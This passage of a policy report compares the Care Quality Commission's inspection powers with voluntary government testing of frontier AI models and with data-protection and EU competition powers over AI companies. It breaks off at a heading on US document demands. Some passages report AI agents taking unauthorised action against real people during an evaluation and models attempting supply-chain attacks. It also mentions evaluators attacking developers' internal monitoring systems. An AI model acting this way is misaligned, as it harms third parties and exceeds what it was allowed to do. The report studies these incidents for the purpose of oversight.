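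Patients' files raise a further problem because the patients are not the ones being inspected. Section 80, also in *Part 1 The Care Quality Commission*, requires the CQC to publish a code on how it obtains, uses and discloses confidential personal information. The CQC's *Privacy statement*, updated in January 2026, explains that inspectors usually look at only a small sample of medical records, often in anonymised form, and rarely take copies. Patients can ask their care provider to mark their records as off limits to inspectors, and the CQC will respect this except in rare circumstances. The NHS's general opt-out from data sharing does not bind the CQC in the same way. The CQC also treats its notes of staff interviews as confidential, though it may share them to protect someone at risk.

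AI developers hold similarly confidential material in their users' conversations, which can contain medical details, business secrets and confessions. An inspector might need to read some of these conversations to investigate an incident. With a code like the CQC's in place, a company could no longer reasonably cite confidentiality as grounds for refusing all access.

The CQC is also testing covert methods under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. For example, it could send an inspector undercover or ask a care worker to gather information at work. It reserves these methods for suspected unregistered care and for concerns that its normal powers cannot resolve. It has no power to install hidden cameras in care services.

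### Mid Staffordshire and the well-led question

The CQC began rating leadership after a scandal at Stafford Hospital, which the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust ran. Between about 2005 and 2009, staff there neglected many of their patients. Some lay in soiled bedding. In the emergency department, receptionists with no medical training decided how urgently new arrivals needed care. The CQC's predecessor, the Healthcare Commission, had relied heavily on hospitals' own declarations that they met its standards. It investigated Stafford only after high death rates and complaints drew its attention, and it published its report in March 2009, just before it closed.

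Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries. The second examined why the authorities had missed the neglect for so long, and made 290 recommendations in February 2013. Francis found that the trust's board had not listened enough to patients and staff. It had concentrated on waiting-time targets, its finances and its bid for foundation status, which would give the trust more independence. One emergency nurse told the inquiry that she had repeatedly reported poor care and pressure to falsify waiting times, and that colleagues had threatened her.

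An inspector walking through the wards could have seen the soiled bedding. To find out why nobody had fixed the problems, the inspector would also have needed to learn what the board knew and how managers treated people who complained. The paperwork was not enough, because records that staff have altered to satisfy managers, like the false waiting times, will look fine to an inspector who talks only to managers.

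Until 2013, the CQC used generalist inspectors to check whether providers complied with standards. That year, after a series of critical reports, it began sending larger and more expert teams, under three chief inspectors. They asked five questions about each service: whether it was safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led. The CQC rated each answer as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate.

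### How inspectors judge leadership

A well-led inspection relies on the same powers as any other visit. Inspectors can send a written demand for board papers before they arrive, or copy the papers on site. Minutes and risk registers show which problems reached the directors and what they decided. Inspectors can then check that account in private interviews. For example, if the chief executive says anyone at the hospital can speak up, an inspector can ask a junior nurse about it without a manager present.

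Incident records provide a third check. Registered providers must notify the CQC of certain events, including serious injuries and allegations of abuse, so an inspector can arrive with a list of incidents and look for them in the board papers. If a hospital notified the CQC of several serious injuries and its board discussed none of them, the inspector can ask the directors why. Inspectors of AI companies could make the same comparison only if developers had to report incidents as they happened. Otherwise, the company would choose which incidents the inspectors knew about.

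Private interviews depend on staff being willing to speak and on inspectors following up what they hear. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report*, published in September 2026, devotes a chapter to a CQC inspection of the Countess of Chester Hospital in February 2016. Doctors there had become increasingly worried about deaths and collapses on the neonatal unit. The CQC had the legal power to interview them alone, but more babies came to harm in the months after the inspection. Juries later convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse on the unit, of murder and attempted murder. Pilling, Barlow and Payne (2026) report in *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* that the inquiry found "a complete failure" to protect the babies, although doctors had raised repeated concerns.

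The effect of ratings on care is also uncertain. In 2018, researchers from Alliance Manchester Business School and the King's Fund, a health think tank, found that good contact between inspectors and providers could prompt hospitals to reflect on their leadership and culture, but they struggled to identify any significant effect of the inspections and ratings themselves. Such an effect is hard to isolate because hospitals with good ratings may have been good already.

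### What the Dash review found

In July 2024 Penelope Dash, who chaired an NHS board in London, gave her interim findings from a review of the CQC that the government had commissioned. She found that some inspectors had never been in a hospital, according to National Health Executive's *Future of the Care Quality Commission determined*. The health secretary, Wes Streeting, declared the CQC unfit for purpose. He also increased the government's oversight of it, according to the official announcement, *Government acts after report highlights failings at regulator*.

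*Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* (Dash, 2024) found that the CQC carried out about 6,700 inspections and assessments in 2023–24, compared with almost 15,800 in 2019–20. The pandemic accounts for some of the fall, because the CQC paused routine inspections in March 2020. But pandemic restrictions had ended more than two years before Dash reported.

Many ratings were out of date as a result. The average rating was 3.9 years old, and the oldest for a general hospital dated from June 2014. About 19% of the places the CQC could inspect had never had a rating. In 2015 the CQC took 142 days to re-inspect a service it had told to improve, and by 2024 it took 360. A provider that had fixed its problems could keep a poor rating for most of a year, while hospitals hesitated to discharge patients to it and councils refused it contracts.

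The inspections had also become narrower. From 2015 to 2019 around 90% were comprehensive, but in 2023 fewer than half were. The CQC had reorganised itself that year, replacing departments for each sector with mixed local teams. When a team was short of staff, an inspector of care homes might have to inspect a mental health service. New computer systems made uploading evidence so slow that inspectors could make fewer visits. Providers waited months for reports, and some reports contained passages copied from other providers' reports. The CQC sometimes calculated an overall rating from inspections several years apart, which Dash said "cannot be credible or right".

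CQC staff had expected many of these problems. Employees, union representatives and senior advisers told Dash that they had warned the CQC's leaders about the changes and felt ignored. Dash accepted that any reorganisation meets some resistance, but was struck by the scale and consistency of the complaints. The CQC's leaders had failed to listen to their staff, a fault Francis also found in the Stafford board.

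The more than 125 staff who emailed Dash may not have been typical, but the inspection counts come from the CQC's own data and are hard to dispute. None of her ten conclusions was that the CQC lacked legal powers. It had the same rights of entry in 2024 as in 2015, when it inspected more thoroughly and returned sooner. Those rights let inspectors enter the building, open the files and speak to staff in private, but they do not ensure that the CQC employs enough inspectors or that those inspectors can tell whether a ward is providing poor care or is only busy.

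### The state of the CQC in 2026

The CQC (2024) accepted the main recommendations of Dash's review and of a second review by Mike Richards, its former chief inspector of hospitals. It promised to organise itself around expertise again, with at least three chief inspectors covering hospitals, primary care and adult social care. The CQC's entry powers stayed the same as it moved from generalists to specialists, back towards generalists, and then towards specialists again.

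In August 2026 the CQC's *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services* reported 9,646 completed assessments, ahead of a target of 9,000 by the end of September. The update gives no starting date for the count, so the total is hard to compare with the annual figures in Dash's review. The CQC was also piloting separate assessment frameworks for each sector, and its board had just approved plans to rebuild its computer systems.

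The NHS Alliance's survey *Rebuilding trust in the CQC* (November 2026) found that leaders of NHS trusts still met many of the problems from 2024. Some said reports were faster and better and relations with local inspectors were steadier, but these improvements were not yet the norm. Two years is a long time for an inspectorate to spend recovering from a reorganisation. The trusts are not neutral judges of the CQC, since it inspects them, but they have little reason to invent delays.

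### What an AI inspectorate could borrow

An AI inspectorate could adopt the well-led question almost unchanged. It would ask whether a developer's directors learn about safety problems, whether staff can object without retaliation, and whether the company follows its own rules when they are inconvenient. It could judge this from board papers, incident reports and private interviews, as the CQC does, and publish its findings after giving the company a short period to correct errors in the draft. Developers' fees could fund the inspectorate, just as fees from providers made up 87% of the CQC's £234 million budget in 2018–19.

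The CQC regulates tens of thousands of services, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an AI inspectorate could examine each of them thoroughly every year. It would need to, because developers often release several models in a year. By the time a rating reached the average age of the CQC's, the company would have replaced all its products. Finding skilled inspectors would be harder. An inspector who had never worked on a large model would be easy to mislead, so the inspectorate would need to include engineers on its teams, as the CQC does with clinicians and pharmacists.

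Investors and customers would like a single overall grade, but it might do some harm, because a "good" could hide a weak security team at a company with excellent testing. Separate, dated judgements would be safer, even if fewer people read them.

The CQC could not carry out such inspections itself, because the 2008 Act covers only care providers and related public bodies. The NHS advises that anyone who provides a regulated activity must register with the CQC, even if they provide it through digital technology. If an AI developer ran an online clinic, the CQC would therefore regulate the clinic but not the developer's training and release of models.

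Parliament would first have to require registration for training or releasing frontier models, since registration is the source of most of the CQC's influence over providers. It would also need to give inspectors an express right to test models, which the UK AI Security Institute currently does by agreement. And it should close the gaps in the 2008 Act by requiring staff to answer questions, extending interviews to people who have recently left, and letting inspectors order a company to preserve its records. Unlike the American nuclear regulator, the CQC has no resident inspectors, so it often has to reconstruct events from whatever records the provider has kept.

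### The release-decision case

Under current law, the CQC could do nothing about the AI developer that cut its tests short and released a model over the safety lead's objection. Suppose Parliament extended sections 60 to 65 to frontier AI developers and made releasing a model a regulated activity.

The inspector could copy the messages and the test records on site, or demand both in writing. A visit would be better because the inspector could search too, instead of relying only on the company's staff. It could also be unannounced, though the inspector might still need an employee's help to use the message archive. The inspector could see from the records where unfinished tests had stopped, but nobody would have to explain why they had stopped unless ministers had made regulations under section 65.

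Inspectors could interview all three employees in private, the executive as a manager or officer and the other two as people working at the premises. The company could not insist on sending its lawyer. But none of the three would have an express duty to answer, and if the safety lead had resigned over the release, inspectors would need their consent to interview them. This is a serious weakness, since the person who objected is among the most likely to have left.

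The inspector probably could not run the missing tests, because checking that a computer works is different from experimenting on a model. The company could refuse and argue the point in court, and if it lost, it would be fined at most £2,500.

The greater risk to the company would be to its registration. If the inspector concluded that the release might expose people to harm, the regulator could urgently add a condition to the registration requiring the company to withdraw the model until it had finished the tests. The company could appeal, but the model would stay withdrawn in the meantime.

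## Voluntary access for AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

Governments that set up AI safety institutes from 2023 hired people who could test models but gave them no legal right to enter a company or demand anything from it. The CQC, by contrast, can enter a hospital but has no clear right to experiment on an AI model.

### The Bletchley and Seoul commitments

Organised government testing of frontier models grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The leaders of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies agreed there that governments and developers would collaborate on testing the next generation of models, before and after release (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

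The statement sets no terms of access, such as a notice period or a requirement that companies hand over their models. The participants described their plan to carry it out as a "shared ambition". In its press release, the UK government called this a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe. That described the aim fairly, but the companies still decided who could test their models.

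Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". This wording favoured the United States, since most leading developers are American. The participants added that other governments remained responsible for protecting their own citizens, but did not say what those governments could do if they couldn't get access to a model.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not declare any system safe and will have no responsibility for release decisions. The government wanted outside testing because companies ran most evaluations of advanced models internally, and nobody else could verify the results. According to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the US Commerce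 Department created its own AI Safety Institute the same month, on President Biden's instructions. In 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This improved on Bletchley because it gave outsiders a standard to hold each company to, but it added little on access. The companies would consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They would also explain how, "if at all", governments and others took part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by stating that it gave governments no access to its models.

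### What the testing agreements cover

The US institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Under these agreements, it would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. CAISI later renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

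In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement by its parent agency, NIST, developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can measure what a model can do even if the public version would refuse. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

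The British arrangements have developed piecemeal. In April 2024 the UK and US institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. The AI Security Institute has since described voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security, a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and work with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. In 2026 its staff also tested the monitoring systems that frontier developers use internally by attacking them. This goes beyond testing a finished model because it examines one of the company's own safety measures, but it requires much less access than reading the company's messages or board minutes would.

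The announcements leave out much of what an inspector would want to know:

- how many days before release a company must deliver a model, and whether it must be the final version;
- whether evaluators can examine the model's weights;
- what they must keep confidential;
- whether the company can delay or veto publication.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

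### The testing record

In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the UK institute reported that it had begun testing models before release. Politico reported that April that most of the leading companies had still not given it their new models in advance. When the institute published its first technical results in May, it identified the models only by colours, so readers could not tell which companies had weak safeguards.

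The two institutes named the models in their joint reports later that year. They had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. Anthropic released its model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report followed on 18 December. The companies, unlike their customers, could therefore act on the findings before release. The institutes called the o1 findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

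The UK institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to officials cited in MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, NIST reported. The two figures are hard to compare because one model can go through several evaluations. Neither shows how many models the institutes requested but did not get.

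Institutes have often had little time to test models. The UK institute, for example, had a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests, but probably not to investigate a strange result, build a new test and discuss the findings with the developer.

Even so, the British testers have found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from CAISI. The companies chose what to list, but they had no obvious reason to favour the UK institute.

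Testing AI models can be dangerous. During a routine cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, the AI Security Institute found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. The institute disclosed the incident and tightened its security. Any law that gives officials a right to test models would also need to require those officials to contain the models during testing.

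### The White House request of September 2026

The UK institute's access depended on the US government as well as on the companies. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official justified the request partly "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The official also said the government wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners.

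Anthropic had already restricted one model, Mythos 5.1, to a set of US organisations while it worked with the government to widen access. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also covered the models the two companies launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

The Trump administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. That is more than twice as long as the institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The interruption must have been longer for Mythos 5.1.

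No company broke a law or, as far as anyone has shown, an agreement, and there is little sign that Anthropic or OpenAI wanted to exclude the institute. A British statute might have helped, because the companies could have told the White House they had a legal duty to cooperate with the institute. A statute would have helped less against an outright ban. Earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cited. A company facing both a British demand and an American prohibition would probably obey the government of the country where its staff and offices are.

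### The two institutes in late 2026

The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, some recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. No British law requires a company to give it a model. In November 2026, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) but warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. By then, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), ministers had proposed a clause that would let the government inspect and test AI companies.

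CAISI is much smaller. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan, and found that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff. In April the administration removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

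The public now learns little about CAISI's tests. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented an executive order, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

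The White House has also drawn CAISI closer. In October it planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there to report to two presidential advisers, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). One of the two was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had asked the companies to keep their models from the British. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought that working nearer the president could bring it more money and prominence. Both could happen, since CAISI has no legal powers and has to rely on influence, but outsiders cannot check whether it has softened its reports while they remain secret.

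American companies have no general legal duty to submit models to CAISI. In September President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. On 9 October, according to The Straits Times, his AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Such a duty would be useful, but it would not give evaluators the right to test a model or visit a company.

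### Arguments for voluntary access

Voluntary access was quick to arrange. Parliament could hardly have debated and passed an inspection law in the three months between the Bletchley summit and the UK institute's first pre-release tests. Even a good law passed in 2023 might have described the technology poorly by 2026. Agreements are easier to revise, and CAISI deliberately kept its own flexible.

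Companies may also be more open with people who cannot punish them. AI developers have given government evaluators models without safeguards and let them attack internal monitoring systems, whereas a care provider may well answer a written demand from the CQC through its lawyers.

Companies benefit from granting access. Government evaluators can use restricted knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks to run tests that a developer could not design alone. The institutes also find weaknesses that the company can fix before criminals exploit them. The arrangement gives both sides a reason to continue and builds trust between technical staff who understand each other's work.

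A company gains much less from letting outsiders find out whether its managers ignored a safety lead than from letting them test its models. The incentives that lead developers to share models may therefore leave them reluctant to share messages and meeting notes. American banks share a great deal with examiners who have legal powers, and keep their legal privilege when they do, which weakens the argument that such powers would make AI companies less candid. A legislature could give the same protection to AI companies that volunteer information, while keeping a power to compel those that do not.

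### Arguments against voluntary access

The main objection to voluntary access is that the company selects the evidence. It can supply an early version of a model that differs from the one it releases, or never mention a riskier internal model. Either could lead to the "abstraction error" that Brundage and colleagues warn about. Evaluators can ask about other models but cannot search for them.

Another objection is that access can end at any time, as it briefly did in September 2026. This could make an institute cautious about criticising companies whose next models it hopes to see. There is some evidence that the UK's AI Security Institute has resisted this pressure. On 28 September, during the interruption, it published its finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. An institute that wanted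 to win back OpenAI's favour would probably have waited. But this is only one report, and other evaluators, or the same institute under more pressure, might leave such findings out.

The most serious weakness of voluntary access is that no one has to act on a finding. If evaluators conclude that a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides what to do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned about this kind of disagreement, and listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the British framework.

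The US government showed that it can block a release in 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days before Anthropic took it offline, and its evaluations had little influence on the outcome, according to Transformer. Presidential advisers and cabinet members fought over the decision instead. A developer could reasonably object that officials may withdraw its product without giving much weight to the government's own technical experts. A law that specified which findings lead to which consequences would be fairer to the company and safer for the public.

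On balance, voluntary access has worked fairly well for testing the models of willing companies. It has not given either institute a dependable way to examine how those companies make decisions, and it is least useful when a company has something to hide.

### The institute and the hospital inspector compared

The table compares the UK AI Security Institute with a CQC inspector working under the Health and Social Care Act 2008.

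| Power | CQC inspector | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Enter premises | Yes, without consent or a warrant, but not by force | Only by invitation |
| Inspect and copy records | Yes, including computer records | Only what the company shares |
| Demand information in writing | Yes | Can only ask |
| Interview staff privately | Yes, but staff have no express duty to answer | Only if those involved agree |
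| Require an explanation | Only if ministers have made regulations | Can only ask |
| Test an AI model | No clear power | Yes, by agreement, often before release |
| Publish findings | Must publish inspection reports | Publishes some results; terms agreed with companies are mostly secret |
| Penalise refusal | Can prosecute; fine of up to £2,500 | No |
| Stop the activity | Can suspend or restrict registration | No |

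The institute has the advantage in only one row, but an important one. It employs people who can test a frontier model, and the CQC does not. It is weaker on everything that would help it learn why a company released that model. Giving the institute the CQC's powers would fill most of those gaps but also turn a research body into a regulator, and some of the engineers who now talk freely to its staff might stop.

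### The release-decision case

Suppose that the developer whose managers cut the tests short had a testing agreement with the UK institute.

An institute could ask a company for messages about a release, but the company could refuse without giving a reason. The company might share its completed test results, since evaluators often need these to plan their own work. It would have less reason to volunteer records of tests that staff had abandoned, and the institute might not know those tests existed.

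The safety lead, the engineer and the executive could all decline to be interviewed. The safety lead might want to talk, but would risk losing their job or breaching a confidentiality agreement. The committee listed weak protection for whistleblowers among the ten gaps it identified. The company could also insist on sending a lawyer to any interview it allowed.

The institute would be more likely to get access to the model than to other evidence. If the company cooperated, the institute's staff could run the tests the company had not, perhaps on a version without safeguards. But a company rushing to release might have cut the institute's testing time along with its own. After the release, evaluators could still use the public version like any customer, though its safeguards might hide the abilities they most wanted to measure.

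If they found something dangerous, they could warn the company and ministers, and might be able to publish. CAISI would be in much the same position, except that its public reports have been on hold since June 2026. If the company refused either institute access, it would risk embarrassment and the loss of some goodwill, but it would not be fined and could keep selling the model.

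## General search and document powers that already reach AI companies

Unlike requests from the UK institute, demands from data protection and consumer protection regulators are legally binding on AI developers. These regulators have had compulsory powers over technology companies for years, and several have used them on AI developers since 2023. But legislators designed each power to enforce the law that grants it, not to find out whether a model is safe to release.

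### Data protection in the United Kingdom

AI companies that offer services in Britain come under the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, because they train models on text that includes personal data and store what users type. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the ICO can send them a written demand called an information notice. According to the *Data Use and Access Act factsheet*, Parliament has since clarified that a notice can require documents. Before that, a company might have argued that it had to answer questions about a document but not hand it over.

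An assessment notice is closer to a power of entry. It can require a company to let ICO staff onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, explain both, and let them watch it process personal data. The ICO can waive the usual waiting period if it reasonably suspects a breach. However, it can interview only willing staff. Since February 2026 it has also been able to make a company commission and pay for a report by an approved person. The law firm Kingsley Napley compares this power to the Financial Conduct Authority's skilled person reviews.

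Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has allowed the ICO to issue interview notices, which require a person to attend and answer questions. Unlike the CQC's interview power, this power covers anyone who has ever worked for the company. The ICO normally cannot require the interview until the time for an appeal has run out, but in an urgent case it can require one after 24 hours. Knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer on an important point is an offence.

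The ICO can issue an interview notice only if it already suspects a breach of data protection law. People can refuse to answer if the answer would expose them to prosecution for most other crimes, and they need not disclose legal advice about data protection.

If a company refuses entry, the ICO can ask a judge for a warrant. Officers with a warrant may use reasonable force, seize documents, and operate and test equipment that the company uses to process personal data. That wording is closer to a right to test a model than anything in the CQC's sections. But getting a warrant takes time. In March 2018, under an older law, the ICO announced on a Monday that it would seek a warrant to search Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. Its officers entered that Friday evening, so anyone who wanted to delete evidence had most of a week to do it.

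The maximum fine for defying any of these notices is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is enough to concern a large developer, unlike the CQC's £2,500.

In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, before releasing it to Snapchat users. It closed the case in May 2024, after Snap had carried out a fuller assessment. The ICO reviewed Snap's pre-launch checks much as an AI safety inspector would, but it could consider only risks to personal data.

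In February 2026 the ICO opened formal investigations into X and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over how they handled personal data in developing and deploying the Grok chatbot, according to AP's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026). The ICO's interview power came into force two days later. In *One year on* (2026), the ICO promises to use its new powers "where necessary for the most serious cases".

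Other data protection authorities can act quickly. In March 2023 Italy's regulator, without entering an office, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks.

### Competition inspections in the European Union

The European Commission carries out unannounced inspections, often called dawn raids, to look for evidence of cartels and abuses of market power. Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 (EUR-Lex, 2009) lets its inspectors enter business premises and vehicles, examine and copy business records in any medium, and ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents. Inspectors can also seal rooms and records to stop staff from removing or altering evidence overnight. In 2008 the Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal.

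A company must submit to a European Commission inspection only if the Commission has ordered it by formal decision. According to the Commission's *Inspections explanatory note* (2021), a company can sign for its copy of the decision without agreeing to the inspection. If the company resists, the member state must help the inspectors, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge can check that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot question whether the inspection is necessary. Refusal can cost up to 1% of annual turnover, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it continues.

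Article 21 extends inspections to other places, including the homes of directors and staff. The Commission must reasonably suspect that the place holds business records that may help prove a serious breach, and a national judge must approve the inspection in advance. Inspectors in a home may look at and copy records but may not seal anything or require explanations. An AI law could use the same approach for engineers who work from home.

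Legal privilege also protects companies less than it does in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that advice from in-house lawyers is not privileged in these investigations, so a company could not protect an internal discussion by copying one of them in.

However, Article 28 allows the Commission to use the information it collects only for the purpose for which it was acquired. If inspectors looking for a cartel among AI developers found messages about an abandoned safety test, they could not use those messages to build a case about safety. The closest example of such a raid so far took place under French law in September 2023, when France's competition authority searched the local offices of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models.

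### The Temu inspection

The Commission has similar powers under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which covers subsidies from outside the EU that distort competition. From 2 to 5 December 2025 it inspected the Dublin premises of WhaleCo, the Irish subsidiary through which the Chinese group PDD Holdings runs the online shop Temu. On 31 July 2026 it accused both companies of obstruction.

The European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Grounds to Temu over possible obstruction of inspection* describes failures to meet several basic requests from inspectors. They had asked Temu to explain how it managed its EU business and which IT tools and systems it used to do so, and to provide specific books and records. An inspector who does not know which systems a company uses cannot tell where to search. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a request for a list of its message archives,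 test databases and internal models.

Temu (2026) replied that it had "cooperated fully" and complied with every request. The Commission's findings are provisional, and Temu can see the file and respond before the Commission imposes any fine.

Houthoff's *New step in FSR enforcement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies these as the first formal obstruction proceedings under the regulation. It adds that if a company withholds information, the Commission can decide the main case on "the facts available", and the result may be worse for the company than if it had cooperated. This could deter companies more than the fine does. A company that expects its records to prove a serious breach might pay 1% of turnover to keep them hidden, but hiding them helps it much less if the regulator can assume the worst.

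An earlier inspection under the same regulation led to a dispute about files stored abroad. In April 2024 Commission inspectors visited the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for staff mailboxes held on servers in China. The Commission also asked for a legal hold on the mailboxes, to prevent anyone from deleting their contents, according to a court order published by BAILII. Nuctech asked the EU courts to suspend the demands. The courts refused in August 2024 and again in March 2025, mainly because the company had not shown that complying would cause serious and irreparable harm, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*.

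The main case went to a hearing in April 2026, according to *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) by VBB, the law firm that argued it. The outcome matters for AI because most frontier developers run their research from the United States. If a European office does not have to hand over files that its parent keeps elsewhere, inspectors there might find little about how the company tests its models.

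### Access to algorithms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and applies its strictest rules to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 69, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, gives the Commission the usual rights to enter, copy, seal and ask questions. The Commission can also bring outside experts and require a company to provide "access to and explanations on" its organisation, IT system, algorithms and data handling. Unlike the CQC's powers, Article 69 expressly covers algorithms, and the duty to explain them needs no further regulations.

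The Commission has so far relied on written demands when investigating AI under this Act. In May 2024 it required Microsoft to hand over internal documents about the risks of Bing's generative AI features. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, and later that month it opened a formal investigation. An order to preserve documents takes little time or effort, and the Commission could issue it before knowing what the documents contained.

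On 31 August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings it within Article 69. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra obligations, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the decision to stay open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

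Article 69 lets inspectors examine records "related to the provision of the service". Records of tests on a model that runs in ChatGPT probably qualify, but records of tests on a model that OpenAI uses only internally may not. The EU AI Act gives the Commission separate powers over the models themselves.

### The search of X's Paris office

French police searched X's office in Paris on 3 February 2026. The city's prosecutor announced the search, and X confirmed it the same day. Vandoorne and Haq report in *French offices of Elon Musk's X platform raided by Paris cybercrime unit* that the prosecutor's cybercrime unit carried out the search with help from Europol, the EU's police agency.

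The investigation began in January 2025 and concerned suspected manipulation of X's algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data. It later grew to include Grok, which had posted Holocaust denial and sexualised images of women and children, according to Berry's *France* (2026). X called the investigation "politicized" in a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *French police raid X offices, summon Musk in widening probe*.

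Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews in April, and planned to question employees as witnesses. Musk did not appear. In May the prosecutor put investigating judges in charge of the case and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X and xAI under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). If any of them ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation. In August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime unit, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

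The police did not need X's agreement to enter its Paris office, but they were investigating suspected crimes, and xAI does not build Grok in Paris. Through the search, they could recover material held at the office but could not make an executive in the United States come to France and explain a decision.

### Document demands in the United States

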